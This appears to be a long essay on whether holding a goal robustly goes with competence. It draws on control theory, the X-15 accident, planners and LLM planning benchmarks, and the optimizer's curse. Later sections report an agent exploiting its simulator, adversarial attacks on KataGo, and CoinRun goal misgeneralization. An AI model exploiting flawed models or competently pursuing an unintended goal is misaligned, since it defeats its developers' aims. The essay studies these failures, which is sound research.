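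The word "model" can also mislead. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) analyses a version of the theorem in which the model is a mapping that a theorist draws between the controller and its environment, not necessarily a separate mechanism that the controller consults. That version also assumes that the controller can run autonomously while it regulates, which many real controllers don't do. For example, a controller that keeps a noisy system within a safe margin has to keep reacting to the noise.

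A model of the wrong disturbance may help very little. In the room with *K* = 9, adding an oscillator with a gain of 1, tuned to a wave of one radian per hour, cancels that wave completely. If the wave's frequency is 10% higher, the remaining error is about 9% of the disturbance's size, compared with 10% without the oscillator. A stronger oscillator would reduce the error over a wider band of frequencies, but it would completely cancel only the one it was tuned to.

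Recent work still relies on this advance knowledge. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) designs controllers for several agents that must reach a state where no agent can gain by changing only its own action. The method learns from data instead of a model of the system, but each agent still needs an internal model built from a known disturbance generator. The paper leaves inferring an unknown generator from data to future work.

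Some changes make the room's controller fail however good its internal model is. If the heat pump's wiring is reversed, for example, a higher gain only makes the error grow faster. A limit on the heat pump's power causes a less obvious failure. Suppose the pump can supply at most 5 units of cooling or heating while the sun supplies 10. The room stays 5 degrees too warm, and the controller's running total of the error keeps growing. When the sun goes in, this total keeps the pump cooling at full power, which brings the room to 5 degrees below the target. After a long sunny spell, the room stays that cold for nearly as long as the spell lasted. Engineers call this windup and usually prevent it by freezing the total when the equipment reaches its limit.

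### Optimal but not robust

Engineers had good reason to expect that one optimised controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, would hold its objective when conditions changed a little. The regulator minimises the total of the squared errors, multiplied by a weight *q*, plus the squared control effort. It applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and it needs measurements of the full state, meaning every variable that affects what the system will do next.

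For a system with one control input, such a regulator stays stable if the actuator (the motor, valve or heat pump that carries out its commands) is stronger than the designer assumed by any amount, or weaker by up to half. It also tolerates a lag of up to 60°, a sixth of a cycle, at the frequencies where lag is most dangerous. These safety margins hold whatever weights the objective uses, even though it doesn't account for errors in the model.

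Most real controllers can't measure the full state, so the standard approach is to estimate it with a Kalman filter, which simulates the system and corrects the simulation as noisy measurements arrive. The filter and the regulator together are optimal under the usual assumptions about noise. However, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed stability margins.

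Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one input and one noisy measurement. Let *m* be the true strength of the actuator divided by the strength that the filter assumes, and let *σ* be the intensity of the noise that disturbs the system. The controlled system can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{fh}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad h = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

If *q* and *σ* are both 1, an actuator 6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an actuator only 0.01% stronger does so. Doyle gives a similar condition for actuators that are too weak, and the margins for error in both directions can be made arbitrarily small.

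The filter's simulation uses the assumed actuator strength, so when the actuator moves the system further than the simulation predicts, the estimate is wrong and the controller corrects for a state that the system isn't in. The margins shrink as *q* rises, so putting more weight on the objective makes the controller less able to achieve it after a tiny change in actuator strength. Engineers had often treated raising *q* as a rough way to make a design less sensitive.

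The counterexample shows that optimality doesn't guarantee robustness, though many optimal designs are robust. Doyle concluded that engineers had to test the stability margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter as if the system had extra noise. This makes the filter less accurate under the original noise model, but may make the whole system safer.

### Robustness in one place, fragility in another

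No control system can be designed to eliminate all fragility. In the 1940s, Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a limit on how well feedback can counter disturbances of different frequencies. The sensitivity, |*S*|, is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. If |*S*| is 0.1 at some frequency, feedback removes 90% of the effect, and if it is 2, feedback doubles it.

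Suppose the heat pump in the room responds to each new command with a one-hour lag. Under proportional control, the sensitivity at frequency *ω* is

$$|S(\omega)| = \frac{1+\omega^2}{\sqrt{(1+K-\omega^2)^2+4\omega^2}}$$

With *K* = 9, feedback cuts the effect of very slow disturbances to a tenth of what it would be without feedback. But if passing clouds make the sunshine rise and fall every 1.8 hours, the cooling arrives so late that the temperature swings are 1.8 times as large as they would be without feedback. With *K* = 99, feedback cuts the effect of very slow disturbances to a hundredth, but multiplies the effect of a 37-minute cycle by about five.

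Bode's integral expresses the trade-off exactly:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, so improvement at some frequencies must be offset by harm at others. This result holds if the system is stable with and without control and its response falls off fast enough at high frequencies. The room without the lag doesn't meet the last condition, but all real sensors and actuators have some delay. If the system is unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a hand, the total is greater than zero and the trade-off is worse.

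In theory, a designer could spread the harm over such a wide range of frequencies that it would be negligible at any one of them. Real equipment responds only up to some frequency, so most of the harm has to fit into a limited band. Good designers put it at frequencies where they expect few disturbances.

Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, see a similar pattern in organisms and advanced technology. Their framework, highly optimised tolerance, describes systems that have specialised internal structures and are "robust yet fragile". They argue that these features are closely tied to complexity and are not accidents of evolution or design.

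In a hypothetical example, a forester has 100 firebreaks to divide between an east wood and a west wood. 90% of lightning fires start in the east wood and 10% in the west, and a fire in a wood with *r* firebreaks burns 100/*r* hectares. Dividing the firebreaks equally gives an average loss of 2 hectares per fire. The best division for these conditions, 75 in the east and 25 in the west, reduces the average by a fifth, to 1.6. But if the weather changes so that 90% of fires start in the west, this division loses an average of 3.7 hectares per fire, almost twice the 2 hectares still lost with an equal division.

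How far this generalises is uncertain. Bode's integral is a theorem about feedback loops, whereas highly optimised tolerance is a way of thinking about many different systems, some of which may be able to become robust without giving up much else. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides supporting evidence for one broad class, finding that networks with linear dynamics can't maximise both performance and robustness. A network that responds efficiently to outside signals or carries information over long distances is more sensitive to changes in its own connections.

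### Controllers that adjust themselves

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it operates. This gives it a limited ability to learn, so it might hold its target in a wider range of conditions than a controller with fixed settings.

Suppose the room's controller raises its gain whenever there is an error, at the rate *dK*/*dt* = *x*². This works well if the room behaves exactly as the first equation describes, because a higher gain always means a smaller error. But suppose the heat pump and the thermometer each have a six-minute lag that the designer ignored. The system is stable only while *K* is below about 24. With constant sunshine of *d* = 10, the error never reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising. The temperature gets closer to the target for two days. After about 53 hours the gain passes the limit and the room starts to swing between too hot and too cold, and these larger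 errors raise the gain even faster.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) identified a fault in the leading adaptive algorithms of the time. Earlier proofs that these algorithms were stable assumed that the designer's model had the right form and only its numbers were unknown. Rohrs and colleagues considered systems with unmeasured disturbances and fast dynamics that the model left out. They showed that the error equations contained two operators with infinite gain, which means that a limited input can produce an unlimited response. A target that oscillated at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance, could push the controller's gain up until the neglected dynamics made the system unstable.

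When Rohrs and colleagues published the work in a journal in 1985, an editor's note said that it had already been discussed for years, and the journal printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström alongside it. According to a 2021 timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society, researchers then developed various modifications to counteract the instabilities and, much later, some guaranteed robustness margins. One such modification lets the gain leak away slowly. If the room's rule becomes *dK*/*dt* = *x*² − 0.1*K*, the gain settles at about 9 and the system stays stable, but the room remains about 1 degree too warm. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes guaranteeing practically useful margins as a long-standing open problem, and offers a solution for linear systems whose states can be measured.

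### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. It was a severe test for any controller because the same tail movement had little effect at the top of the flight, where there was almost no air, and a powerful effect a few minutes later in thicker air. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive system called the MH-96, which was designed to raise its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly and then keep the gain near that point.

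NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the system flew 65 times, with mostly good results. Its designers didn't need accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Engineers once coated one side of the horizontal tail with about half an inch of experimental material, and the aircraft handled as before. For flights out of the atmosphere, the pilots considered the adaptive system better than fixed-gain control because it damped oscillations earlier during re-entry.

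But the gain was often far from the critical value. Electrical noise or rapid control movements could drive it too low. At high altitude it rose to its maximum, and slack in the mechanical linkages could keep it there too long as the aircraft descended into thicker air. Large commands could also saturate the system by exceeding what its electronics or actuators could deliver. Saturation hid the small oscillations that the system used to detect excessive gain, so the gain kept rising. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

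On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance began about a minute after Major Michael Adams launched. The aircraft drifted off its heading, reached 266,000 feet, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet in an upside-down dive. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, he then had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But the MH-96 began to oscillate, which prevented it from reducing its gain as the air grew denser. The pitching became more violent until the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

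The accident board concluded that the heading changed because Adams was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. It found that the electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and added to his workload, and that the MH-96 had caused the break-up. It recommended giving ground controllers a heading display and medically screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

NASA reopened the case decades later, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal crew accident, up to then, in an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, put much less of the blame on the pilot. They trace the disturbance to arcing in the motor of an experimental probe, which management hadn't required anyone to test in flight-like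 conditions. They also fault the aircraft's design and the ground controllers, who kept telling Adams he looked good despite signs of malfunction. They find no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the manoeuvres for the experiments.

The two investigations agree about the break-up. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to structural loads from the control surfaces, which the MH-96 was driving back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The MH-96 was known to do this near maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues think the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disconnected the system when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to.

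In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether modern methods would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin with a reconstruction of the MH-96, but recovered and completed the flight with a modern adaptive controller. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller.

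That is too strong, because the modern design explicitly allows for lost effectiveness and actuator limits, so its designers had prepared it for this kind of test. The simulation also differed from the real flight in that the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin. And according to Barshi and colleagues' timeline, the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams first reported the spin, which doesn't fit well with a lasting loss of one surface. The study does show that adaptive systems don't inevitably fail as the MH-96 did. NASA evidently agreed, because its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, has an adaptive controller. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says the controller borrows concepts from the X-15.

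### Designing for a stated range of uncertainty

Control engineers have a good answer to Doyle's counterexample. The optimal controller was fragile because its designer had optimised it for one exact model, and nothing in the cost penalised sensitivity to errors in that model. Robust control, which developed largely in response to such failures, makes the uncertainty part of the problem. In one common form, the designer specifies a set 𝒟 of possible systems and looks for the controller *C* with the lowest worst-case cost *J*:

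$$\min_C \; \max_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \; J(C,\Delta)$$

In the room with the two six-minute lags, allowing for a stronger heat pump means accepting a larger error. The room is stable while the gain multiplied by the heat pump's strength is below about 24. A designer who is sure that the strength is 1 can use a gain of 20, which leaves 4.8% of a constant disturbance. But if the heat pump turns out to be a quarter stronger, the room becomes unstable. A designer who allows for any strength up to 2 has to keep the gain below about 12. A gain of 10 is safe across that range, but when the strength is 1 it leaves 9.1% of the disturbance, nearly double the error with a gain of 20. If the strength is 3, the room is unstable even with a gain of 10.

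Doyle and Csete describe robust control as "ubiquitous but hidden", because the evidence that it works is mostly the skids, stalls and crashes that don't happen. Its success weakens any argument that hard optimisation must make a system brittle, since optimisation can produce robustness if the objective includes it. But a designer still has to specify the range of conditions the system should handle. A very wide range sacrifices performance for protection that may never be needed, while a narrow one may leave out something like an arcing motor. A worst-case objective doesn't remove the tradeoff described by Bode's integral, in which reducing sensitivity to disturbances at some frequencies increases it at others, but it can stop designers from unknowingly putting the increase where it would be disastrous.

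### What a controller keeps constant

In the conditions it was built for, an integral controller has about as much goal fidelity as any system could. It returns the room to exactly the same temperature after any constant disturbance that the heat pump can counteract, using a thermometer and one stored number. High fidelity therefore doesn't require general competence. Doyle's example also counts against the view that stronger optimisation makes a system more faithful, since putting more weight on the objective made the system easier to push off its target.

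The thermostat can hold its target with little ability of its own because people have done the difficult work of choosing the target, connecting the heat pump the right way round and deciding which disturbances matter. A system that had to hold its objective in conditions its designers hadn't considered would need to do some of that work itself, and might well need broader abilities to do it. So control theory doesn't rule out a link between fidelity to an objective and competence in more open environments.

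The controller also regulates only the thermometer reading. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, integral control brings the reading exactly to the setpoint and leaves the room 2 degrees too cold. Adding more integral terms or a better model of the sunshine wouldn't help, because the controller has no other information about the temperature. This failure looks very different from the X-15's, where the control system wasn't holding the aircraft to any course in its last seconds. The room's temperature is stable and the controller counteracts every attempt to warm it, so an observer could reasonably conclude that its goal was a colder room.

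## What do planning and search systems show?

Unlike a thermostat, which can regulate only the one quantity it was built to control, a classical planner can work towards any goal that its user can state in the planner's vocabulary. It takes a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal.

### How a planner works

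Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote STRIPS, one of the first planners, for a wheeled robot called Shakey. The institute worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972, according to Nilsson's *Shakey The Robot* (1984). The robot could find routes and rearrange simple objects.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give the example of fetching a box from the next room. STRIPS stores the state of the world as a list of statements, such as "the robot is in room 1", "the box is in room 2" and "a door connects the rooms". For each action, it stores what must be true beforehand (the preconditions) and which statements the action removes and adds. To push a box through a door, the robot must be in the same room as the box, and the door must lead out of that room. The action removes the old locations of both and adds the new ones.

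The goal is another statement, that there is a box in room 1. STRIPS tries to prove it from the list and fails, so it looks for an action that would add the missing statement. Pushing the box from room 2 into room 1 would add it, but the robot has to be in room 2 first. Being in room 2 becomes a subgoal, which the robot can achieve by going through the door. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back. In harder problems, several actions could add each missing statement, so STRIPS has to search a branching tree of possible plans.

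If someone wanted the robot in room 3 instead, STRIPS would use the same descriptions to find a different plan. Modern planners are more general still. One program can plan how to push boxes, run a lift or deliver parcels, if someone describes each domain in a standard language, PDDL. But nobody could give STRIPS the goal of a dry box, because its descriptions contain no statements about dryness and no action that affects it.

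A planner's flexibility comes from its search method and its description of the world, which people write before giving it a goal, rather than from optimising for a single goal. Planners therefore don't directly support the claim that pursuing a fixed objective makes a system generally competent, though they do illustrate Richens and Everitt's point that one model can serve many objectives.

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns would reach the goal, assuming that its model is correct. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways and ten in about 59 million, so in practice a planner may run out of time or memory on a large problem and return nothing. If it returned a mistaken plan, that would be a sign of a bug in the program.

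### A robot with the wrong map

Correct reasoning from a false description can still produce a useless plan. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, an early paper on the institute's work, argued that a robot must monitor its plans if its software can't fully model its surroundings. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes PLANEX1, the program that monitored Shakey's plans.

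PLANEX1 works out which conditions the remaining steps need at every point in a plan. Before each action, it checks these points backward from the end of the plan and continues from the first one whose conditions currently hold. This lets it skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat steps that failed. If the conditions don't hold at any point, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan that would get the robot back to one of those points.

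In Fikes's example, Shakey has to push three boxes together, but its model contains three mistakes. The model places the first box away from the second when they are already side by side, omits another box that is in the way, and lists a closed door as open.

Shakey sets off for the first box and bumps into the unknown one. It backs away, photographs the obstacle, adds it to the model and tries another route. It finds nothing where the first box should be, so it takes another picture and corrects the box's location. PLANEX1 now skips the step of pushing the first two boxes together. Shakey goes to fetch the third box from the next room and finds the door closed, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room.

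Fikes presents this as an anticipated run, not a record of a real one. It still clearly illustrates goal fidelity, since the model and the plan change several times while the goal stays the same. The robot recovers partly because its designers had prepared for such problems, for instance by programming it to take a picture after a collision.

PLANEX1 also checks the goal against its model, not the room. If the model wrongly showed all three boxes together, PLANEX1 would report success without moving the robot, just as a thermostat with a faulty thermometer can leave the heat off in a cold room.

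### Plans written by language models

A language model can write a plan too, but it may make mistakes that a sound planner can't, such as lifting a block that has another block on top of it. *PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of planning tests, and GPT-4 did poorly on most of the ones that involved stacking blocks. The best-known part of PlanBench has 600 problems with three to five blocks. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, contains the same problems with the actions and properties renamed.

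Renaming an action from "stack" to "forgive" doesn't change a classical planner's search, because the planner uses names only as labels. A language model that relies on what it has read about stacking may do much worse on the renamed problem. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of the 600 renamed problems, and a version trained to follow instructions solved 7. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) cites continuing poor results as evidence that approximate retrieval from memory isn't enough for robust planning.

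Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, but only 52.8% of the renamed ones and 37.3% when the new names were random.

Five blocks make a small problem by the standards of planning research. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) therefore created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They compared language models with three strong planners, which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The language models had one attempt at each task and couldn't use tools, and a separate program checked their plans.

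| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved more tasks than any of the planners when the names were normal. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about preparing and serving sandwiches, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners typically solve a task within seconds on a single processor core, while the models need clusters of specialised chips. Planners also have a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest plan, not just a valid one.

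With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning often identified the original puzzle from its structure, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also suggests that a model may have relied on prior knowledge of blocks problems. But recognising the puzzles can't fully explain Gemini's small drop, because it never recognised four of the eight domains and its net loss there was only 7 tasks, the same as in the four it did recognise.

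A model that can reason may still score lower after renaming, because names carry information. A person who learned chess from a rulebook that replaced its terms with random syllables would also make more mistakes.

Success on these tasks also doesn't guarantee success on other kinds of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on topological problems, which concern properties such as connection and enclosure. It compares questions that require only reasoning with tasks that require a plan. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.5% on reasoning and 49.8% on planning. On the easier level, it scored 81.9% on planning, while people scored 99.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had done well against the planners, but its planning average here was only 22% of its reasoning average. A classical planner couldn't attempt such tasks until someone described them in its input language.

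A model that writes an illegal plan makes a mistake despite having a complete and correct description, unlike Shakey, whose planner, STRIPS, reasons correctly from a false one. The mistake doesn't serve a rival goal, since nobody can carry out an illegal plan. As models make fewer such mistakes, they more often achieve the goals people give them. This gives the linkage claim some support, because reasoning errors limit a system's competence and also make its pursuit of its goal erratic. The support is modest because models in these tests never had a reason to pursue a different goal.

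### Why more search can do harm

With a perfect model, more search takes more time but can't lead to a worse plan. It can when a planner ranks its options by estimates that may be wrong. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. This happens because the option probably ranked first partly by luck.

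Suppose that *n* options are all truly worth 0, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is then the largest of *n* errors, which on average is

$$E[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n)] = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(*x*) is the normal density at *x*, and Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other errors are smaller than *x*. The result is 0.85 for three options, an example that *Optimizer's curse* quotes from Smith and Winkler. It rises to about 1.54 for 10 options and about 2.51 for 100, so a planner overestimates the option it picks by more when it considers more options.

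In that example the planner overestimates the value of its choice but loses nothing by it, because all the options are equally good. More search can even improve the choice while the overestimate grows. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 10 options has an average true value of about 1.09, and the best-looking of 100 about 1.77. Smith and Winkler found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, and a later correction to their figures did not change this pattern.

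Extra search does harm when it adds options that the planner can judge only poorly. Suppose the planner has one well-tested plan, which it correctly values at 1, and also considers untested plans, which are all truly worth 0 but which it values with the same errors as before. With one untested plan, it still chooses the tested one 84% of the time. With 10, it does so only 18% of the time, and with 100, almost never. The average true value of its choice therefore falls from 0.84 to almost 0.

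A partial remedy is to discount each estimate according to how unreliable it is. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which judges how far to trust each estimate from the whole group of options. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that an article a year later took the same approach to a similar problem. When the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, every estimate should be halved, which leaves the ranking unchanged. When some estimates are more reliable than others, discounting can rank a well-tested plan above one that scored higher by luck. The method works only if the planner has a fair idea of how large its errors are.

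### Looking less far ahead

Errors in a model can also build up over a plan. Suppose a mouse can take a piece of cheese worth 1 beside it or head for a piece worth 3 that is 30 steps away. In its model every step succeeds, but in reality each has a 5% chance of ending the trip with nothing. The mouse expects 3 from the long trip, but the true average is 3 × 0.95³⁰, or about 0.64. A mouse that planned only 10 steps ahead would do better, because it would never consider the distant cheese and would take the piece worth 1.

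*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar effect when an agent estimates its model from data. Planners usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Jiang and colleagues observe that shortening the horizon cannot improve the plan if the model is exact. When the model is estimated, a shorter horizon can lead to a better policy, even though the agent is still scored on the distant rewards.

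Jiang and colleagues' explanation resembles the optimiser's curse. An agent that maximises only its next reward has one best policy, whatever its model predicts about the future. As the horizon lengthens, more policies could be the best, depending on how the world works. The agent must choose among more candidates with the same limited data, so it is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this planner overfitting and restates their finding that intermediate horizons work best. The best horizon gets longer as the agent collects more data and its model improves.

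A designer may therefore get better results by giving the planner a slightly different objective from the intended one. This is evidence against the idea that optimising the intended objective harder always achieves it better.

Better next-step prediction doesn't always produce better long-horizon plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model, and the one that predicted the next step best was the worst for long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much recent history they used, and three versions are too few to establish which difference caused the result.

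### An agent that exploited its simulator

An optimiser can exploit flaws in the model it is trained on. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) with an agent that had to survive in a video game while monsters threw fireballs at it. They first trained a neural network to imitate the game, then trained the agent entirely inside this imitation.

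Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called the temperature to control how random the simulated game was. When they made the game almost deterministic, the simulated monsters threw no fireballs, whatever the agent did. The agent usually got the perfect score of 2,100 in the simulation, but in the real game it did worse than an agent that moved at random.

*World Models* (2018), a longer account of the work, reports that more randomness made it harder for the agent to exploit the simulator's flaws. Agents that did well in the more random simulations generally did better in the real game. The extra randomness has much the same purpose as a robustness margin in control engineering, since it penalises strategies that work only if the model is exactly right.

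The agent was optimised for survival throughout, and it achieved a perfect score in the simulation it trained in, so more training there could not have improved it much.

### Superhuman Go programs

Such failures seem unlikely in Go, where a program can simulate the simple rules exactly and so has a correct model of the game. The remaining source of error is its estimate of who is winning, which it needs because it can't follow every line of play to the end.

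In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by playing against itself. One part of its neural network suggests moves and another estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use the network's output for any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

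The adversary won all of its 1,048 test games when KataGo played without search. It wins by luring KataGo into positions with a large ring of stones, which KataGo's network badly misjudges. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before its position collapsed. The adversary is otherwise a very weak player and loses to human amateurs.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. At 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is far stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

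A person can also exploit the weakness without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win over 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

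KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one updated network. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. First, they examined later versions of KataGo that had practised many more of these positions. Second, they ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the current adversary and the adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo. Third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They trained new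 adversaries against each defence.

| Version of the Go program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

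The rows involve different adversaries and amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the defences precisely. All the attacks in the table exploit variations on the same weakness. People see these variations as similar and find them about equally easy to defend against, but what the network learned about one didn't carry over well to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. An adversary exploiting it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 steps, though more search largely protected against this attack.

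The defences made successful attacks take more resources, and each round of training produced a program that nearly always beat the adversary it had trained against. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They also cite a network that combines the two designs and is more robust, though still vulnerable. The published version of their study (2025) again concludes that none of the three defences withstands an adversary that can adapt to it.

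Tseng and colleagues suspect that training a program only against itself causes the weakness, since the transformer has it too. An opponent with the same blind spot has no reason to aim for these positions, so the program gets little experience of them. Optimisation removes errors that come up in training, and millions of games of self-play evidently did little to correct this one.

### Did KataGo lose its goal or its skill?

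KataGo's losses look like failures of competence rather than the result of pursuing a different objective. Wang and colleagues found that with more search, KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately and lost less often. More search should help if KataGo's objective is winning but it misjudges some positions, because search carries it closer to the point where the outcome is clear. If it had learned a different objective, such as capturing as many stones as possible, more search would make it better at capturing stones, and there would be no particular reason for it to win more often. KataGo also chose moves that it rated as almost certain to win, which fits the first explanation.

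How we judge KataGo's defeat depends on how we describe its goal. Its network's estimate of winning is more like a belief about the goal than a separate goal, because the estimate changes when search finds new evidence about who will win. If we instead treat maximising that estimate as the goal, KataGo pursued it faithfully even as it lost.

An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues is harder to classify. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early. The game then ended with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Human players would normally have agreed to remove the adversary's stranded stones before counting, and KataGo would have won. The early pass could be described as a mistake under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, or as an attempt to win by human conventions. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely, but that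 result doesn't show which description is right.

The adversary is a good test of whether pursuing a fixed objective makes a system generally competent. Wang and colleagues optimised it hard for one objective, beating KataGo, and it learned to do that almost perfectly. But it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and hobby players can beat it.

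## When trained agents meet new conditions, do skill and goal survive together?

KataGo seems to have lost because it misjudged unfamiliar positions, although it was still trying to win. A trained agent can also fail by keeping its skill but using it to bring about something its developers didn't want. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes treating skill and goal as two separate dimensions of robustness. Researchers usually measure robustness by how far a system's score drops when conditions change, but the score can drop just as far whether the agent has broken down or is competently doing something else.

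The idea came from Mikulik's work with Hubinger and colleagues, who gave the example of the red doors. They call the training objective the base objective, and the objective of a learned search the mesa-objective. If the two diverge in a new situation, greater skill only helps the system achieve the wrong thing. Mikulik suggests that people might sometimes prefer a system that gets totally confused. He also admits that there was no obvious way to measure his two dimensions.

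*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using learned models of its environment and of reward. A better model of the environment would make the agent more capable, but if its reward model is biased, it would also pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. One of them uses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent scores only by reaching the coin, which is worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with varied layouts, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with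 the coin in a random place.

The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

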